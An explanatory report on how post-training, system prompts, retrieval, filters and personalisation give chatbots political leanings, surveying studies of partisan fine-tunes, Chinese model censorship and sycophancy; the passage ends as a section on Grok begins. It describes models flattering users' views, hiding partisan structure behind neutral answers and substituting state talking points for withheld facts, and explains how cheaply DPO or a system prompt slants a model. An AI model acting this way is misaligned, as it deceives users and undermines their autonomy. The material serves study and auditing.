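# How adjusting language models after training can shape users' political beliefs, and why this is seen as a threat to autonomy

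## What post-optimisation is and who can do it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and people ask them political questions, such as what a party stands for, whether a carbon tax works or whom to vote for. Developers adjust a model after its first round of training, before releasing a chatbot that runs on it. The firms that build products on the model adjust it again, and many of these adjustments affect what it writes about politics.

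Researchers worry about adjusting language models after training because conversations with chatbots can change people's stated opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a standard test of how language models influence users' views, separates three worries: that a widely used model pushes a whole electorate in one direction, that it changes people's views in ways unconnected with the truth, and that it undermines their autonomy by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. Individual autonomy is a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs and aims through their own reflection. The first two worries bear more on collective self-government, the capacity of citizens to form opinions together and act on them without control by an unaccountable party. How serious these worries are depends partly on how the adjustments work and who can make them.

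### What a base model learns

A language model uses a network of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights slightly each time, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Nobody marks which sentences are true or which opinions are decent. The result is a base model, which can only continue text.

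The training text includes manifestos, editorials, sermons and forum arguments from every side, and good predictions depend on clues about who is writing. A base model given the first lines of a trade-union leaflet will probably continue the leaflet, and one given the opening of a libertarian blog post will probably argue for lower taxes. It can express many political positions but has no fixed one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that a model at this stage tends simply to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones.

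Before post-optimisation, a model's political answers can be unsteady and still lean one way, because some views fill far more of the training text than others. Governments can alter these proportions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because state filtering had already shaped the Chinese text available for training.

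A model's political tilt is hard to measure because its answers can depend on the form of the question. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked nine models for their stance on each, through five multiple-choice questions and two requests to write a reply or comment. A model's stance on the same post sometimes changed with the form of the question. Later training can also hide a tilt without removing it. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the internal workings of a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training meant to align it with human values, and found that its partisan structure remained intact even though its answers were neutral. One small model is weak evidence about much larger commercial ones, but the result is a reason not to treat neutral answers as proof that a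 model has no partisan structure.

### A word without a standard meaning

Post-optimisation means any adjustment of a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text, whether it changes the model's weights or only the instructions and material the model is given. The term is not standard, and searches of the web, preprints and the medical database PubMed found no text that uses it for language models. Writers on the ethics of political influence use other terms. For example, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, an essay on what AI could do to democratic values, describes models as "post-trained" by the methods explained below.

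Post-training is the usual term in machine learning, as in the title of *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers also use "alignment" for bringing a model into line with chosen values, and "steering" for pushing its answers in a particular direction. "Optimisation" by itself means something different. In *Large language model developments*, Treleaven, Sharkey and Craciun (2026) use "optimizing LLMs" for work on efficiency, privacy or robustness, and explicitly distinguish it from alignment.

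In its narrow sense, post-training covers only changes to a model's weights, which leaves out the ways of changing an answer that take the fewest resources. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) uses a wider definition. Its 48 techniques include prompting and document retrieval but exclude filters on a model's output, because a filter changes neither the model nor its context. That exclusion is awkward when the subject is political influence, because a user who gets no answer about a massacre is in the same position whether the model declined or a filter deleted the reply.

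### Methods that change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest method. Somebody writes or collects example prompts with the answers they want, and training continues on these pairs by lowering the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the desired answer, $D$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to that answer after that prompt. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to produce answers like the examples. The model learns in the same way as in pre-training, but from a much smaller, hand-picked set of text. Whoever picks the examples sets how the model lays out a recipe and also the tone it takes on political topics such as immigration.

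Updating every weight of a large model takes many specialised chips. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less hardware because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 add-on for it contains 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is less than one per cent as many. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do this on modest hardware. If a company does not release the weights, outsiders depend on whatever fine-tuning service it chooses to sell.

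Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. Coyne describes four steps. Annotators rank candidate answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The designers combine the rankings where several people judged the same answer. They then use the results to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they fine-tune the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

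Training the reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) as a reply to $x$. The score of an answer is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent; if the winner's score is one point higher, it is 73 per cent. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The equation doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so a preference for clear prose and a preference for politics the annotator agrees with can both raise the same score.

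The last step then solves

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is now a collection of prompts. The first term is the average score of the answers that the model generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers the model now gives. It is zero when the two models behave alike and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of parting. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange text that happens to score well.

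The choice of $\beta$ has political consequences, because a low value can turn a modest majority in a small group of annotators into near-unanimity in the replies that users get. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose there are only two possible answers about rent control, A and B, the reference model gives each equally often, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their scores then differ by about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40). With $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the 60–40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and answer A appears 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal solution but shifts the replies in the same direction.

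Who makes up that majority depends on decisions that users never see. The designers choose the annotators, write their instructions, and decide how to check their work and whether to keep their disagreements or average them out. Coyne complains that companies rarely explain what the annotators are for. They may be extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may be supplying evidence about facts or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority as representatives of the public, in which case the designers would need to select them at random or as a representative sample. Ball and Hackemann point out that a provider with an agenda could recruit only sympathetic annotators and brief them carefully. It could also do without them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, written principles guide the training, and editing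 principles takes less work than gathering new comparisons.

RLHF is expensive, since it needs annotators, an extra model and a great deal of generated text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution with less machinery. Rearranged, the ideal solution above makes an answer's score equal to $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels and the separate reward model drops out:

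$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The other symbols keep their meaning, and $D$ is a file of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. No annotator needs to have compared the two answers, so a person with a political aim can label the left-wing reply as preferred and the right-wing reply as rejected, or the reverse. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers used DPO, LoRA add-ons and party manifestos to align two models with left or right views.

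These methods affect a model's values to different degrees. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the values a model expresses through the stages of training and finds that supervised fine-tuning sets most of them. Standard preference training changed little afterwards, because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs that expressed different values, preference training did reshape the model's values, in ways that depended on the algorithm. Anyone looking for the source of a political tilt should therefore start with the example answers used in fine-tuning, unless the preference pairs were designed to differ politically.

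A user is unlikely to notice any of this, because nothing in the conversation shows that the model's weights have changed, and few people keep old answers to compare with new ones.

### Methods that leave the weights alone

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message by the provider that makes the model or the deployer that offers it in a product. Editing one costs almost nothing, takes no training in machine learning and can affect every new conversation at once. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts that in January 2023 OpenAI began its prompt with the words "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", to help give the model one default character. Users usually cannot see the prompt. According to Ball and Hackemann, changes in the political tone of xAI's chatbot Grok apparently came from such edits.

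With retrieval, the product searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Treleaven and colleagues write that this is attractive because the model can draw on current facts without retraining. The deployer pays for a database and a search system, and gains some control over which newspapers, think tanks or ministries the answer uses. Retrieval is the easiest of these methods for a user to check, because many products link to their sources, but users cannot tell from the links what the search left out.

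Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before the model processes it, or the reply before the user gets it. Some look for keywords, and others are trained classifiers, which cost more to develop. Both providers and deployers can install them. Users can occasionally see a filter at work. Ball and Hackemann cite a case from the *Financial Times*, whose journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

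Memory and personalisation use information from the user, such as past conversations, a profile or a remark about voting Green. The product stores this information and adds some of it to later prompts. This costs little, and the deployer controls the system, though users can often read or delete what it has stored. Even when users can see a stored entry, they can't easily see how it affected an answer about, say, pensions. It is also hard to compare answers across users, because two people with different histories may get different answers to the same question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which reports experiments with invented user biographies, warns that models may adapt their political stance to a question's wording and assumptions and to information about the person asking.

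### Who can reach which layer

Ball and Hackemann's broader claim is that alignment methods serve whatever purpose their controller has. The techniques that stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a historical event. They map three layers of intervention:

| | Filtering of pre-training data | Post-training | Control at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
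| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering pre-training data happens too early to count as post-optimisation, but it is a useful comparison because a model cannot supply information missing from its training unless somebody adds it later. The grades are Ball and Hackemann's judgements, not measurements. "Superficial" describes the effect on the model itself, and a system prompt that changes no weights can still influence every reply users get.

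Providers can work at all three layers, and governments mostly act through providers. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann give less attention to outsiders who fine-tune somebody else's model, arguing that they have limited resources and reach. The point about reach is stronger, because open weights and LoRA let a small campaign group afford to build a partisan chatbot, but persuading a million people to use it is much harder. Deployers deserve more attention than they get in the map. A news site or government department that licenses a model already has an audience, and it can write the system prompt and choose the documents without changing the model's weights.

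### Leaning, persuasiveness and effect

Public debate about "biased AI" confuses three properties that researchers measure in different ways. A model's political leaning is its consistent tendency to favour one side on contested questions, through the positions it takes, how it frames the issue or what it leaves out. Its persuasiveness is how well it can move people towards whatever it argues for. Its actual effect is how much it changes its users' views, given what they ask and how often. Experiments estimate a persuasion effect, which is the average change in users' stated attitudes compared with a control group, in percentage points.

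Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, criticise earlier work for measuring the views a model expresses but only assuming its influence, when the two "need not move together". They measured both. Across 31 models, views were moderate on average because strong positions on single topics cancelled each other out. In a randomised experiment, voters who discussed an issue with a chatbot were up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. A model that scores as centrist overall could therefore push users left on one issue and right on another.

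A model does not need a political leaning to be persuasive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a project that tested nineteen models on more than 700 political issues and found that a high density of factual claims drove their persuasiveness. A deployer can direct this skill toward any political position with one line in a system prompt. A leaning may even make a model less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think the model is biased, which suggests that a leaning nobody notices could influence people more than an obvious one.

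An experimental result also does not translate directly into an effect on an electorate. A five-point shift among people assigned to discuss an issue will shrink if few users raise that issue on their own, or if the change fades within a week. It could grow if users encounter the same tilt every day.

### Intended and unintended tilt

A model's political tilt can be deliberate or accidental. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, distinguishes machines that people use to manipulate others from machines that change beliefs as a side effect of optimising some measure, such as engagement. A deliberate tilt can be narrow. Min et al., in *Propaganda AI*, used a small, biased set of texts to implant a stance tied to a single concept, so a user who never raises that concept would not see it.

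Developers can shift a model's ideology by accident. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless material shifted models' ideology even on topics the material didn't cover, and did so more than putting the same examples in the prompt. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems stayed within about one percentage point of the original, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the shift.

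Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, is a more familiar unintended result of training. If annotators or users reward agreeable answers, training produces more of them, and the model leans whichever way the user does on political questions. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those left them less informed. OpenAI withdrew one update because it had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

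The user gets the same answer whether or not anyone intended its political slant. Intent matters for blame, the law and the remedy, but tests of a model's output cannot establish it. Establishing intent requires the training data, the instructions to annotators or the company's internal messages, which outsiders rarely see.

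## Setting a model's political leaning through training

Training can give a model a political leaning even when every example answer is accurate and nobody tells the raters to favour a party. Suppose a training prompt for a chatbot asks what a cut in the top rate of income tax would do. One answer opens with who gains, since most of the money goes to high earners. Another opens with incentives, since people keep more of each extra pound they earn. Both are defensible, but someone who reads only the first will come away with a different idea of what the tax cut is mainly about than someone who reads only the second.

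### From raters' choices to a slanted answer

Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the proportions in its example answers. If the people writing the examples use one of two framings three-quarters of the time, the model will use it roughly as often. This section assumes that the writers split evenly between the framings and that the model starts at 50/50.

Raters then compare pairs of answers. Their guidelines don't mention tax, but they favour answers that show concern for people who are badly off. This sways some raters who would otherwise have chosen at random, and framing A wins 62 per cent of the comparisons. Guidelines that stressed individual choice might have led the same raters to favour the other framing.

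Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 62–38 split means a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), about half a point (0.49). For two answers, the ideal solution described earlier becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.25, the last factor is about 7.1. Even odds become 7.1 to 1, so the tuned model gives framing A about 88 per cent of the time. Users now get framing B about one time in eight, although it won more than a third of the comparisons.

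The result also depends on where the model starts. With the same raters, a model that initially used framing A 30 per cent of the time would end up using it about 75 per cent of the time, and one that started at 70 per cent would end at about 94 per cent. The final log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so any lean from earlier training carries over, though a large enough reward gap can outweigh it.

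The slant can spread beyond tax, because the reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen. If answers about tax earned high scores for showing concern for the badly off, answers about rents or tuition fees can shift too. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) suggest that commercial models acquired a liberal tilt partly in this way. In their account, raters tended to reward inclusive answers that avoid harm, and appeals to care and fairness were the least likely to provoke a backlash. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against rating data.

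Other guidelines are openly political. Ball and Hackemann report that in May 2024, China's internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that would follow guidelines drawn partly from Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy.

### Early tests and deliberately partisan models

Much of the early evidence that chatbots lean left came from political quizzes. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 of them to 24 chat models, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. On most of the quizzes, most of the models scored left of centre. On the Political Compass, where each axis runs from −10 to +10, the models averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. But most of them scored as centrist on another quiz, the Nolan Test. Companies have since replaced these models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the scores describe older systems.

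Rozado also tested five base models. They scored close to the centre, which could mean that the lean comes from post-training, but Rozado called the result inconclusive. About 42 per cent of the base models' responses were invalid. In a sample that Rozado checked by hand, the automatic scoring of the base models' answers matched the human reading only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the chat models. Picking answers at random also produces a score near the centre.

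The more solid finding came from deliberately making partisan models. Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, LeftWingGPT, on about 34,000 left-leaning passages from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and machine-written answers. A second version, RightWingGPT, was trained on about 32,000 right-leaning passages from sources including *National Review* and Thomas Sowell. Each set came to roughly seven million tokens, perhaps sixty books' worth of text. On the quizzes, LeftWingGPT then scored on the left and RightWingGPT on the right.

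In 2024, a Brown University team also trained two open models, Llama and Mistral, to lean left or right. According to Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, the researchers supplied a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, and trained the model towards one and away from the other. They drew right-leaning material from Truth Social and left-leaning material from political forums on Reddit. Sherief Reda, who led the work, estimated that it took about a day on a laptop. The team measured the change with the Political Compass and with scores from a GPT model, but left it to later research to test whether such models would persuade anyone.

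In both projects, a small amount of post-training was enough to give a model a political leaning. This doesn't establish that commercial models acquired their leanings the same way, and Rozado warned against reading the results as evidence that companies had deliberately slanted their models.

### The politics of the training data

Finding the source of an ordinary model's political leaning requires its training data, which most companies keep secret. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, therefore studied three models with public data: Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

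| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
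| DPO mix | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less political content, but that content is much more lopsided. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when tested on news articles. Rozado had earlier suggested that models trained on ChatGPT's answers could have picked up its left-leaning preferences, but doubted that this explained the lean in every model.

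Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one calling for free childcare at least three days a week, and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and repeating the question. Across eight policy areas, a model's stance and that of its training data correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as its tuned versions. The base model's stance correlated at 0.91 with that of the late pre-training data, and the fine-tuned version's correlated at 0.96 with that of the fine-tuning data.

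These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each rests on only eight points, one per policy area, and the datasets closely resemble one another. The pre-training sets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match data it had never seen almost as well. The results are consistent with pre-training setting the direction of the lean, but they can't establish it. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, and only OLMo 3 had public data for every stage.

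### One model before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version better isolates the effect of post-training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies found tuned models lean further left than their base models. Neuman and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 12 scales from political science and found the tuned version more liberal by an average of 11 per cent of each scale's range.

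Most of that average comes from a single scale on sexism, and without that scale the shift falls to about 3 per cent. Seven scales moved in the liberal direction, four moved the other way and one did not move. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale. It also got the most liberal score possible on a Pew Research Center scale and 68 out of 72 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. Hardly anyone holds that combination of views. The answers look more like those of a text predictor failing to follow the questionnaire than those of a conservative model that training made liberal.

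Instead of using a questionnaire, Tam gave the same two models 84 sentence openings each to complete. The base model wrote partisan completions from both sides. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with a claim that access is a right, and elsewhere called Medicare for All a disaster. The tuned model responded to every political opening with a balanced summary.

Tam examined a direction in the models' internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, found earlier by training a simple classifier on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Along that direction, the 84 openings spread over 1.75 units in the base model and only 0.40 in the tuned one. Tam then pushed the activity of both models towards particular kinds of partisan content. A push towards anti-Biden rhetoric made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still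 described them neutrally. Tam concludes that training had cut the connection between the partisan structure and the output. The connection can be restored, since in Tam's earlier work a push along the whole partisan direction made the tuned model reverse its stances.

Tam fitted the classifier to the tuned model and acknowledges that the base model's scores on it may therefore not measure partisanship at all. Tam also credits human-feedback training with the change, but comparing the model only before and after post-training can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of supervised fine-tuning.

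### What questionnaires can measure

Neuman and colleagues used questionnaires and found that a tuned model was to the left of its base version, but Tam gave the same tuned model open-ended prompts and found no leaning. Tam attributes the difference to forced-choice questions, which rule out a balanced answer. A model that must agree or disagree that government should regulate corporations more cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides, so the test can't distinguish a liberal leaning from a habit of picking certain answers when forced to choose.

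Other critics have argued that the quizzes are unreliable because a model's answer can change with the wording. Rozado replied that the results consistently leaned the same way. Scores typically varied by about 8 per cent between retakes, even though the text around each question changed at random. But Rozado accepted the complaint about forced choice and warned that opposing strong views can average out to a central score, as Aldahoul and colleagues later found.

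Later research supports a position between the two. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), newer studies confirm that models lean left but find that early tests exaggerated the lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the large number of papers reporting a left lean shows that it exists. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because studies that use the same questionnaire can all be affected by its faults.

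Forced-choice results have some value, since users sometimes demand a yes or a no. They are also useful for checking whether an update has shifted a model's political leaning, provided both versions can follow the questions. They are a much weaker guide to the long answers that people usually get.

### Refusal and omission as a leaning

Quizzes are worst at detecting a leaning that shows only in what a model omits. A chatbot that discusses the abuses of every government except one favours that government, even if everything it says is true. Researchers have measured such omissions most thoroughly in Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's.

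Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36 per cent of the time, while the non-Chinese models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. Some of these inaccuracies are ordinary errors, but others do not look accidental. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

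Omissions are harder for users to notice than refusals. To find them, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of DeepSeek's R1 model with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. They asked it in Mandarin about 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve topics (1.9 per cent) produced an error or a blank. For another 72 (11.1 per cent), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key terms. None of 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage, had either problem.

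The keyword test is crude, since a good paraphrase would fail it. It also helps explain why the 1.9 per cent is so far below Pan and Xu's 36 per cent. Pan and Xu counted an apology as a refusal, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank responses as refusals. The questions also differed.

Some of this suppression is in the model's weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1 still withheld information when people ran it on their own machines, without DeepSeek's online filters. They collected 10,030 English prompts that triggered this behaviour in R1 but not in three American models. Because they selected the prompts this way, the collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors, only to study how it does so. Only about 3 per cent of the responses were outright refusals. The other 97 per cent were stock political answers favourable to China,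 given in place of the missing information. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 declared that Taiwan has always belonged to China.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has also tested Chinese models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. In a later test with an expanded set of questions, CAISI found that an updated R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each matched about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese. Kimi matched 7 per cent when asked in English. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but the academic studies found a leaning in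 the same direction. All these figures describe older models. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included results on capability and cost but no censorship score.

American models can also withhold political material. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models (Fortune, 2026). The researchers worked from Australia and sent identical political requests about countries with restrictive and permissive speech laws. American models sometimes behaved as if an authoritarian country's restrictions applied to users outside it.

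### Whether the leaning comes from pre-training or post-training

The evidence favours post-training as the main cause of refusals in Chinese models. Pan and Xu reasoned that if the main cause were censored Chinese text in the pre-training data, each model should behave very differently in Chinese and in English. Language mattered, but much less than whether the model came from China. The gap between Chinese and other models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused only 10 per cent of the time, though its academic origins might also explain the low rate.

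Kimi's results fit less well because it agreed with party talking points far more in Chinese than in English. Either Chinese pre-training text or post-training that concentrated on Chinese prompts could cause this difference. Pan and Xu also stress that their study is observational and can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

The origin of the leftward tilt is less settled. The best evidence that it comes from pre-training is that OLMo 3 already leaned left before any tuning. The evidence for fine-tuning is that its data is lopsided and that tuned models lean further left than base models in some comparisons, although base models' unreliable answers weaken those comparisons. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* goes further and treats the lean as a consequence of alignment itself. Research cited by *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal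 Reasoning* offers some support for this, since it found that training for truthfulness strengthened the left lean of larger models. If that holds generally, developers could shift a model's politics while pursuing a goal that few people would call political.

Rozado raised the possibility that a model absorbs a lean in pre-training that shows only once tuning has taught it to answer questions coherently, even if the tuning is politically neutral. The tax example allows for this, since the final answer depends on both the starting odds and the reward. To separate the effects of pre-training and tuning, researchers would have to tune two copies of one base model, one on politically balanced data and the other on ordinary data, and then repeat this on a base model with different pre-training. Neither Rozado nor Ceron and colleagues did this. On present evidence, pre-training probably supplies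 much of the lean's direction, and post-training makes it more consistent. The partisan versions of GPT-3.5 show that whoever controls post-training can also reverse the lean with about thirty thousand passages of text.

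## Steering answers through instructions, retrieval and personalisation

A company can change a chatbot's political answers without retraining the model, by changing the text that the model receives along with the user's question. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and the answer $y$ comes from

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, h, d, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $s$ is the system prompt, $h$ is the conversation so far plus anything the product has stored about the user, and $d$ is the set of retrieved documents. A change to $s$, $h$ or $d$ can change the probability of every possible answer. Post-training is what makes this effective. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research in which models learned to follow unfamiliar instructions from as few as 1,000 examples. A deployer can therefore write an instruction that nobody anticipated in training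 and expect the model to follow it, more or less.

### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a newspaper's chatbot whether immigration lowers wages. The software puts the newspaper's system prompt before the question. The newspaper might use the prompt to request short answers, which sounds neutral but forces the model to pick one or two findings. It might also tell the model to start with the effect on low-paid workers, or to distrust official statistics. Some political instructions are harmless. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a line in Claude's system prompt that identified Donald Trump as president, because the model's knowledge stopped in October 2024. A slanted sentence would be easy to miss in that prompt, which ran to 17,000 words.

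The product may then add information about the user, such as a note that she works in construction and has complained about foreign contractors. The model might helpfully focus on wages in the building trade, but it might also treat her complaint as justified, whatever the evidence. Nobody has to record which party she votes for, since the systems in Timoneda's tests could place users on a left-right scale from a few remarks about a single topic.

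Whoever runs the retrieval system decides which publications it searches, how it ranks the results and how many passages it gives the model. If the search returns three reports of wage losses and leaves out reports that found no effect, the model can quote every source accurately and still mislead the user.

However, a slanted list of sources does not guarantee a slanted answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested Truth Search, a chatbot that Donald Trump's network Truth Social runs on technology from the search company Perplexity. The chatbot cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every query but still scored left of centre on two political quizzes. Many of the articles had little to do with the quiz questions, so they had little influence on its answers. Relevant articles might have had more effect.

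The model's reply draws on the system prompt, retrieved passages and information about the user, which may conflict. For example, the system prompt might require balance while every retrieved passage supports one side and the user plainly wants agreement. Training affects which of these has the most influence, and the deployer can't be sure of the result without testing.

Finally, a filter checks the draft answer and may replace it with a refusal. A filter meant to catch hostility towards immigrants could also block a sober account of wage losses linked to immigration. Outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter, the prompt or training. For example, Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19 per cent in English.

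### Grok's changing instructions in 2025

The best-documented examples of political steering through instructions come from Grok, partly because it answers questions publicly on the social network X. Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's developer, xAI, promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning.

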